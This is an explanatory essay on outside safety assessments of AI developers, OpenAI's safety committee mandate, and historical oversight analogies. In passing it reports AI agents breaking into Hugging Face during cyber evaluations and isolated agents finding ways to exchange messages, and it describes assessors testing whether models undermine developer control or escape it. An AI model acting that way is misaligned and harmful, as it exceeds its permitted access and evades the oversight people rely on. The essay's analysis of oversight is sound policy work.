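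On 5 November METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report on AI speeding up AI research. The review highlighted how much Anthropic was using AI to accelerate its own work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the review alarmed researchers and prompted calls for new regulation. An evaluator's published findings can evidently reach people who might penalize a developer, but no public account suggests that Anthropic changed its plans because of the review.

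### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with a different task for each of the four organisations.

Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI is the most fully described. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

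METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. METR can decide what to look for in that run and how to test the model. The two organisations were still negotiating a second assessment, which would examine whether OpenAI's own monitoring detects dangerous behaviour.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend about six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs on models after training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will watch training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. It will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that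 Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it may still want OpenAI as a customer.

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the four arrangements at OpenAI. "Not reported" means that press accounts and quoted terms do not settle the point.

| Point | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
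| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models undermining control, for agreed models and periods | METR: one training run. Transluce: tests after training. Goodfire: models' inner workings |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Transluce: about six weeks. Others: not reported |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only approved staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | Transluce: approved researchers. Others: not reported |
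| Internal messages | Systems similar to those of risk staff; chat not reported | No access to Slack, the staff chat system | No access to Slack |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. Others: not reported |
| Attestation | Not reported | Required for much of what staff say | Not reported |
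| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Not reported; METR's usual policy is to take no payment | Not reported | Not reported; same policy for METR |
| The developer's own commitments | METR may report on practices | Not in scope | Not in the first phase |

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement, which is called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could ask for the logs and publish what they prove. Without the logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, and it lets readers know when OpenAI has refused. But OpenAI can also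 keep a true, embarrassing statement out of the report in exchange for a sentence saying that it declined to confirm something.

The redaction terms are a similar compromise. OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact information simply because it was unfavourable, and Apollo can publish its own conclusions. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) pointed out that the company can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Other researchers might then know Apollo's verdict without being able to check it.

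### How "employee-like" access narrowed

OpenAI's signed contracts give assessors less than the employee-like access Altman pledged. An ordinary employee can read internal messages, ask colleagues in other teams how something works, and follow a problem from one project to the next for as long as the job lasts. Under the November terms, assessors work on agreed questions for a limited period, without access to the company's chat system. If an unapproved employee contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Unlike employees, assessors may publish, but only within the limits already described.

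Some of the narrowing was public. Later in September, OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. The rule is sensible because neither side can plan without it, but it also meant that each assessor had to negotiate for access Altman had promised. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey that included internal incidents, but its assessment covered a single training run.

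OpenAI also changed which promise people might judge it by. The November announcement cited OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that developers had signed in September. According to ITPro, the accord included independent assessments of safety controls. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the pilots plausibly satisfied the accord but not the pledge.

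Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly promised access, so Balesni asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and, by his account, nobody had a good answer. He has a grievance against the company, so his account may be one-sided, but it fits the terms that OpenAI later published. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for sharing information with outside safety researchers, which may make even approved employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

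OpenAI's promise was specific enough to earn praise in September, but it would still be hard to prove that the company had broken it by November. Altman's phrase had no agreed definition, and OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so it can always answer that fuller access is coming.

The gap matters most for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, which none of the four assessors has been asked to do. Apollo may find that a model tried to escape control, and METR may find behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, but neither would be checking whether managers applied the necessary safeguards, reported incidents to the Safety and Security Committee, or paused work when their own rules required it. To check that, an assessor would need access to records of decisions as well as to models, and internal messages are often the best record of how people made those decisions.

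### "No standards" as a defence

Critics concentrated on OpenAI's control over the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases the company approved the research teams' members and chose which staff they could meet. It also noted that the four organisations worked under very different terms. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, though OpenAI or the assessors had published most of the terms the article criticised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

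OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns so that the industry can agree on good practice. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet approved, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

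No law required OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. Access to the records of its largest training run, with freedom to decide what to look for, is more than outsiders had before 2026. Nathan Calvin called the METR assessment extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. A short pilot also limits the damage to either side if an arrangement goes badly.

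The lack of standards explains why the terms differ between assessors, but not why they fall short of Altman's pledge. He had supplied a standard himself, the access of an employee, and Anthropic had published terms much closer to it a month earlier. METR's October proposals offered another standard. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but does not define the term.

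A group led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements in January 2026, with four "assurance levels" for audits of AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to give reliable results even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A developer could use such levels to state in advance how much checking it was promising, and others could see whether its contracts matched. The levels would not settle who picks the auditor. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", and an auditor at any level might worry about losing the next contract.

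OpenAI's pilots meet the lowest standard on that scale, as time-limited audits of parts of its work. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to continuous checking, but six people who depend on the company's cooperation could not reliably detect deliberate deception. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. It would be the first of the OpenAI assessments to examine how the company makes those decisions, which determine whether it keeps its safety commitments.

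## How vague mandates and deference decide outcomes

Even with access to every record at OpenAI, an outside assessor would find it hard to judge whether managers respect the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's powers apply to "safety and security", but the restructuring agreements don't define that phrase. To conclude that a manager bypassed the committee, the assessor would first have to decide that the matter fell within its powers.

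The manager who draws up the agenda is usually the first to decide whether a question falls within the committee's mandate. If she classes it as commercial, the committee never receives it. The committee, an attorney general or a court could disagree with her, but only after learning what she did, and people rarely notice what is missing from an agenda. Her interpretation therefore tends to stand, although nobody gave her the authority to define the mandate.

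### What "safety and security" could cover

In the California Attorney General's memorandum, the phrase determines which company actions need the committee's approval and when directors must ignore stockholders' returns. If a decision falls outside the phrase, the committee has no say over it, and the company's directors can weigh profit against the mission.

The surrounding text supports more than one reading. The approval right covers actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which refers to the company's processes and practices in developing and deploying models. It must also be consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring. If the committee had mostly reviewed finished models shortly before launch, OpenAI could argue that the right covers launches and little else. The rule on directors' motives is wider, because it applies to safety and security issues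 "related to the OpenAI enterprise". The Delaware Department of Justice's version adds "and its technology".

The rule also extends to all actions and decisions that the committee's members take in that role. Not For Private Gain treats this as part of the definition of a safety and security issue, but it is circular, because the committee may act on safety and security issues and whatever it acts on counts as one. In practice this favours whoever moves first. The committee can claim that any question it takes up is within its mandate, but if it waits for management to ask, management chooses its mandate.

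The table applies a narrow and a broad reading to three decisions.

| Decision | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model to the public | The committee can halt the launch of a new model | It can also halt later changes, such as giving the model new tools or opening restricted functions to more customers |
| Running a risky test inside the company | The committee reviews general testing procedures and hears about failures afterwards | It can require monitoring before a particular test starts, or stop the test |
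| Signing a defence contract | The contract is a sale of an existing product, so the committee has no say and directors may consider the revenue | Supplying the military is a new deployment, so the committee can demand safeguards or refuse, and directors must ignore the revenue |

The agreements expressly allow the committee to halt the release of a new model, so any dispute would be about what counts as a release. If only the initial launch counts, managers could later widen access to Astra's restricted cyber functions without returning to the committee, even though this might increase the danger more than the launch did.

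Whether the committee can stop an internal test depends largely on how one reads its power to require mitigation measures "up to and including" halting a release. Someone who wants a weak committee can read this narrowly and argue that stopping a test goes beyond halting a release. Someone who wants a strong one can read it broadly and argue that stopping a test is usually a milder step than stopping a launch, so the power covers it. The difference matters for the decision by OpenAI's staff on 7 July 2026 to resume the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On the broad reading, staff arguably needed the committee's approval, whatever the drawbacks of waiting. On the narrow reading, resuming was a technical decision for staff, and the committee could only ask later whether the procedures were sound.

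The defence contract is the hardest of the three to classify. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the committee had reviewed it. A model that is safe enough for office work may not be safe enough for military planning, and a safety committee would want to examine a use that the company's tests never covered, although opponents of a review could say that the members know about AI models and have no special standing on military policy. The classification matters most when a contract is large, because directors have to ignore the revenue only if the matter concerns safety or security.

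OpenAI had not explained its own reading by September 2026. Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee was concerned with the whole range of safety and security issues that widely used AI systems raise, not only existential dangers. That covers many kinds of harm, but it doesn't settle which decisions managers must bring to him.

California's attorney general knows more than the public, because OpenAI agreed to give him the contract that contains the approval right, along with any material amendments. But if a manager starts to interpret the same words more narrowly, the text doesn't change, so OpenAI might never send the attorney general the notice required for a change to the committee's authority. Over time, the narrower interpretation could gain legal weight, because courts commonly treat the way parties behave under a contract as evidence of what they meant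 by it. If nobody brought the committee a defence contract for several years, that would help OpenAI argue that the phrase had never covered one.

Outsiders can do little to check compliance with a vague term in an unpublished contract. When Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026, it marked five as "compliant" and eight, including the committee's approval right, only as "presumed compliant". Those eight ratings don't show whether OpenAI kept the commitments.

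In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having High cyber capability. Its safety framework was unclear about whether all such models need extra protection against deceiving or working against their developer, or only those that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI chose the second reading and did not add the protection. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking California's AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Regardless of which reading was correct, OpenAI both wrote the rule and chose the interpretation that let it release the model without the extra protection.

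### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI's contract also relied on a vague term, but in their case both sides had money at stake. Under terms dating from 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) that it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how to measure economically valuable work, how much of it counts as "most", or which humans the system must outperform.

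For years OpenAI alone could decide whether it had met the definition of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one impressive model. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the companies tried a firmer test. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information uncovered, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check that number far more easily than the original definition, but it measures commercial success, and a company could earn that much from a narrow product or build AGI without profiting from it.

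When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Verification would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and none of the announced terms gave it a say over whether the system was safe.

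Ars Technica reported in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the companies had not disclosed how they would choose the experts. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they had also not said who would serve, what criteria the panel would use, or what AGI meant. Researchers disagree so much about AGI that the choice of experts might largely have determined the panel's answer.

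The clause no longer appears to be in effect. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the amendment to be the end of the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel no longer existed.

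The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. It also omits the rights to research methods, which the October terms had tied to the panel's verdict, so part of the arrangement could survive in the unpublished contract. There is no public record of the companies appointing a panel member. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract, so the dispute that ended the arrangement was not about AGI.

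Two companies with opposed interests and expensive lawyers spent almost seven years trying to make the term workable, then settled on fixed dates. No party comparable to Microsoft has a financial stake in a clear definition of "safety and security." A narrow reading would hurt the public, and the attorneys general who represent the public accepted the phrase without a definition.

The term AGI also still matters to OpenAI's Charter, which promises to help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first. OpenAI's own directors would judge when that had happened. In an August 2026 interview, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to outside experts, but OpenAI can now use the term as it likes.

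### Three kinds of deference

A vague mandate does less harm when the people who apply it judge for themselves than when they defer. Deference can happen inside the company, in a public office or in a courtroom.

OpenAI's committee depends on staff for technical facts, but it has less reason to defer to management on which questions fall within its mandate, because engineers have no special knowledge of what the attorneys general meant by "safety and security".

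A public authority can rely on the oversight body, or on the company behind it. Bonta's office said in the memorandum that it was "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations from OpenAI. It also secured meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter. The clause on meetings does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The attorney general can charge OpenAI for outside experts, but only when they review transactions such as a change of control. Delaware's attorney general hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser for her review, but her announcement mentions no technical adviser.

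Both offices therefore probably depend on the committee to judge whether a model is dangerous. Not For Private Gain urged them not to rely only on OpenAI's account, and to require the committee to write down its reasons when it makes each important decision.

A court can defer to a public authority by accepting its reading of the law. American judges did this for much of the twentieth century, reasoning that an agency understood its own field and the statute it administered.

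Deference at one level makes deference at the next more dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that management's account omits a serious problem in 20 of every 100 cases. If a committee, an attorney general and a court each investigated independently, and each found half of the remaining problems, two or three would go undetected. If each accepted the account it received, all 20 would go undetected, and the public would believe that three institutions had checked.

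### The Fermi reactor

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power in the United States, had to decide whether to let a group of companies led by Detroit Edison build a reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. The group, the Power Reactor Development Company, wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses. Engineers had little experience with this type, and a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test the previous November.

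The Commission asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside scientists and engineers, to review the plans. In June the advisers reported that there was too little information to assure that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. They also doubted that the research then planned would provide enough information in time. The Commission kept the report from the public, and Congress learned of it from Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners. On 4 August the Commission granted a construction permit anyway, on the condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor.

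Three labour unions challenged the permit. The Commission held hearings and confirmed its decision in 1959, but a federal appeals court ruled for the unions the following year. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Commission to find that a reactor would give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress had created two steps, a permit to build and a licence to operate, but had not clearly stated which one required that finding. The unions argued that the Commission had to make it before construction. The Commission replied that to issue a permit it needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the same general type could run safely at the site, and that a definite finding could wait for the licence.

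In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Commission's reading deserved respect because the Commission had adopted it while implementing a new law. It had also repeatedly explained its practice to the responsible committee of Congress, which had left the law unchanged. The unions had warned that no regulator would refuse a licence after the company had spent heavily on the plant. Brennan would not assume that the Commission would neglect its duty, and he noted that the company had gone ahead at its own risk.

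Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought the unions' warning was realistic. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" A safety committee that first reviews an AI model days before its launch faces similar pressure.

The Court decided that the Commission could choose when to answer the safety question, and the Commission had already chosen. The Court did not find that the reactor was safe, or that the Commission had been right to overrule its advisers. The advisers had examined the evidence without deferring to anyone and reported that it was insufficient, but the Commission could disregard their report and keep it secret.

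Congress had dealt with the secrecy in 1957, while the unions' challenge was still before the Commission, by making the advisory committee's reports public. It also gave the committee a basis in statute and required it to review every application for a power reactor. The Commission could still reject the committee's advice, but no longer in secret. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, a power the reactor advisers lacked, but its findings are confidential, as theirs were before 1957.

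The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but the plant contained the damage and nobody was hurt. The accident does not show who was right in 1956, because the advisers had complained about missing knowledge and had not predicted a loose plate, and the Commission's defenders could say that the plant's protections had worked.

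American courts now defer less to agencies. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted when the law was new and has kept ever since, which is close to Brennan's reasoning. OpenAI's agreement with California is a contract, so a San Francisco judge would have to decide what the two sides had agreed without deferring to either side's reading. But a case would reach the judge only if the attorney general learned of a disputed decision and thought it worth suing over.

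### The case for loose wording and for deference

Loose wording can cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If lawyers had listed the decisions for the committee to review in October 2025, few would have included whether to resume a test after supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages. The list would probably have covered new models, weapons and theft, and OpenAI could have argued that the July decision was not on it. The phrase "safety and security" can include that decision without an amendment. A precise test can also measure the wrong thing, as the $100 billion definition of AGI did.

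The attorneys general also had practical reasons to accept the phrase "safety and security". Delaware's review had lasted more than a year, and both offices had the most influence while OpenAI still needed them not to object. If they had insisted on a definition, OpenAI would have negotiated each item with its own business in mind, and the result might have been a short list or no agreement. Each side could accept the undefined phrase because it could expect its own reading to prevail later. But any dispute will now arise after OpenAI has completed its restructuring, when the attorneys general have less leverage.

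Expertise and speed are reasons for deference. Staff responding to a security incident at night cannot wait for part-time directors to assess the technical evidence. The Commission also had a reasonable argument in 1956 for acting before it had all the answers. Some of the research on the breeder could proceed during construction, and demanding full proof at the start might have prevented anyone from ever building a new type of reactor. AI developers are in a similar position because they cannot finish testing a model before training it.

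These are good reasons to trust experts about technical facts and to describe dangers broadly, but they don't explain why the company under review should also decide, in private, where its reviewer's mandate ends. OpenAI could keep the phrase unchanged and publish the contract that applies it, which Not For Private Gain describes as easy. Managers could also send the committee a short notice whenever they were unsure whether a decision concerned safety or security. The committee would then choose which cases to take up, and an attorney general or outside assessor could later see which ones it had declined.

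## Petitions and moratoria referred to a subordinate body

Employees, outside experts and members of the public, as well as managers, can bring a question to an oversight body. They can write a petition or an open letter, or call for a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to an activity. The authority that receives the request often refers it to a subordinate body, which is a committee, panel or office that answers to that authority. The result then depends on what the subordinate body has the power to decide, who handles the papers on the way, and whether the disputed activity continues in the meantime.

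### Scientists' objections to using the atomic bomb

By the spring of 1945 the scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished much of their work on the American atomic bomb, and some began to worry about how the government would use it. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a report on 11 June. It warned that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust of other countries and set off an arms race. The group proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any military use.

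Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but could not see him and left it with his office. Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, criticised the report in a covering note for leaving out the lives that the bomb might save by shortening the war.

Stimson's advisory group on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The question of a demonstration went to the committee's scientific panel of Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all senior figures in the bomb project. They answered on 16 June that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It is uncertain whether all four had read the Franck Report or had only discussed the question it raised.

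The panel could only advise a committee that was itself advisory. It also answered a narrower question than Franck had asked. His main argument was about trust between countries after the war, but the four physicists on the panel wrote that they had no special competence in political or military problems. They met part of his concern by recommending that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. In July, however, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

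The Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice on 21 June. Within a week one member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, changed his mind and urged a warning to Japan, but the plan stayed the same. The panel members who judged the proposal for a demonstration had spent years building the weapon, and they were advising a committee that had already made its recommendation. They may still have been right, since the bomb could have failed in front of its audience, or Japan's leaders could have ignored a successful demonstration.

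Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then tried to reach Truman. His petition of 17 July, with 70 signatures, asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard gave the petition to Compton to send through official channels, and Compton passed it to the Army on 24 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August through General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. The Army had ordered the attack a week earlier, and Truman was still abroad. Stimson's staff decided that forwarding the petition would serve no purpose because the proper authorities had already settled the matter. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, before Truman could have read the petition.

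Szilard's petition passed through people who worked for the project it was meant to restrain. They took two weeks to move it from Chicago to Washington while preparations for the attack continued, so nobody had to reject it.

### Petitions under the League of Nations mandates

The League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War, made petitioning a regular procedure. The victorious powers had divided Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire among themselves as "mandates", territories they governed under League supervision. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a group of about ten experts, reviewed how these powers governed the territories. Most members came from countries that held no mandate.

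Under rules adopted in 1923, inhabitants had to send a petition through the government that ruled them, which was usually the one they were complaining about. That government forwarded the petition to Geneva with its comments. The Commission studied both, questioned a representative of the government, and reported to the League's Council. It could not visit the territory. When it suggested hearing some petitioners in person, the governments objected and the Council refused. The Commission also declined to consider petitions that challenged the mandate itself rather than how the government carried it out.

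The Commission could only advise the Council, where Britain and France, which held most of the territories, had permanent seats. A petitioner's complaint therefore passed through the accused government before reaching a council of that government's peers.

In 1928, for example, the Commission considered a petition against New Zealand's administration of Western Samoa, signed by a large majority of the adult men, nearly 8,000 in all. Olaf Nelson, a merchant whom New Zealand had exiled for leading the protests, travelled to Geneva, but the Commission would not hear him. It accepted most of New Zealand's account and put much of the blame on Nelson. In December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a peaceful march in the capital, Apia, and killed up to eleven people. The Commission could not make New Zealand change its policy, which changed only after the Labour Party won the 1935 election. The new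 government recognised the protest movement and allowed Nelson home.

The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *The Guardians* (2015) that the mandates system mattered mainly because it forced governments to justify their rule publicly to an international audience, in language that others could turn against them. In her account, it did not make the territories better governed than ordinary colonies. This public scrutiny had a real effect, but it came slowly and gave little help to the people who had signed a particular petition. The Commission probably could not have had stronger powers, since the governments it supervised had to agree to them.

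### Asking the nuclear regulator to enforce its rules

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, can fine reactor owners or shut reactors down. Section 2.206 of its rules lets anyone petition it directly to use these powers. A petitioner might, for example, ask the NRC to close a reactor until the owner repairs a cooling system.

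The petitioner writes to the NRC's most senior staff official and sets out the facts. A board of staff members considers whether the request qualifies for review, and the petitioner can usually address the board. Within "a reasonable time", the head of the responsible staff office then either starts an enforcement proceeding or explains in writing why not. The NRC's commissioners may review this decision, but the petitioner has no right to appeal to them.

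Courts almost never review a refusal either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave alone an agency's decision not to enforce, because the agency has to choose where to spend its limited staff and money. Four years later, a federal appeals court applied this rule to section 2.206 petitions in *Safe Energy Coalition of Michigan v. NRC*. The petitioners had objected to how Detroit Edison handled workers' safety concerns at its Fermi 2 reactor. A court might still step in if an agency had abandoned its duties altogether, but a single bad decision on a petition would not meet that test.

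The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined the petition process in 2017. Petitioners had filed 38 requests in fiscal years 2013 to 2016, and the NRC had not issued an enforcement order in response to any of them. This record probably understates what petitions achieve, because staff sometimes press an owner to fix a problem without granting the request. Some petitions also lack supporting evidence or concern matters the staff are already handling. But outsiders cannot tell whether the staff refused a weak petition or wrongly refused a strong one, because no independent body judges the petitions.

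A petition from 1995 did contribute to a large change, though indirectly. George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, had complained for years that the operator was moving hot fuel into its storage pool faster than its licence allowed. That August, he and an advocacy group filed a request under section 2.206. The inspector general then investigated how NRC staff had supervised the plant, and in March 1996 *Time* put Galatis on its cover. By the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were shut, and one never ran again. The staff had the power to act throughout, but they used it when the inspector general and the press were examining their own conduct.

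### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to voluntarily pause two kinds of experiment until scientists could assess the danger. The experiments used recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. Berg's group feared that this could produce bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write safety rules.

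The NIH set up the committee within three months. As far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to the pause until an international conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced it with provisional safeguards. The committee met for the first time the day after the conference ended. The NIH published its guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and required others to take place in laboratories with stronger containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or in bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

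Like Stimson's scientific panel, the NIH committee was a subordinate body. It could only advise the director, who made the rules. But the director also controlled the grants, so universities that broke the guidelines risked losing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted recombinant DNA into the cells of two patients abroad without the required approval. The NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost research funding.

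The NIH promoted the research it was restricting, a conflict of interest that had also troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, although many did voluntarily. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and referred the question to a panel of residents. The panel recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's rules with some additions, and in 1977 the council made those rules binding on everyone in the city, including private firms.

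The recombinant DNA pause was also an easier case than most. The scientists who called for it were restricting their own research, and the experiments they gave up for a few months were a small part of their work. Their rivals were under the same rule, so nobody fell behind by obeying it. Over the following years the feared bacteria did not appear, and the NIH relaxed most of the restrictions, so we don't know whether scientists would have kept to the rules for decades at serious sacrifice.

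AI developers don't depend on government grants, so no public funder can directly copy the NIH's method. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware found a different kind of leverage over OpenAI.

### The letters against OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers asked the two attorneys general to stop the company's planned restructuring. Goldman, in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that they called the plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. On 5 May OpenAI announced a revised plan that left the nonprofit in control. The campaigners wrote again on 12 May because they saw many of the same faults in the new plan. The revised plan would also remove the caps on investors' profits, which had reserved everything above a certain return for the nonprofit.

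The attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring in October but did not stop it. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

According to the campaign's own comparison, OpenAI's first proposal would have dropped, or left without any guarantee, six protections in the old structure. The majority of independent directors and the Charter survived in roughly their old form. The priority of the mission over profit, the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general's oversight survived in a narrower form. The nonprofit lost the sixth protection, its right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. It received about 26% of the company, more than the 9% to 19% implied by earlier reports, but gave up its claim to profits above the caps.

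It is hard to say how much of this the letters achieved. They did not cause Delaware's review, which had begun before the first letter, and Elon Musk was suing over the same plan. The letters gave the attorneys general detailed legal arguments and a sign that people would notice a weak settlement. The power belonged to the attorneys general, who could take OpenAI to court. The company badly wanted to avoid that because SoftBank, one of its largest investors, could cut its contribution by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

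The attorneys general in turn referred the continuing work on safety to the Safety and Security Committee, a subordinate body inside OpenAI. The campaigners had won a better structure from an authority that could say no, but that structure relied on a committee whose willingness to do so was still untested.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the 1,134 people who had signed by the launch came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. By the autumn nearly 1,400 people had signed. One of them, Jasmine Wang, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff at the leading laboratories.

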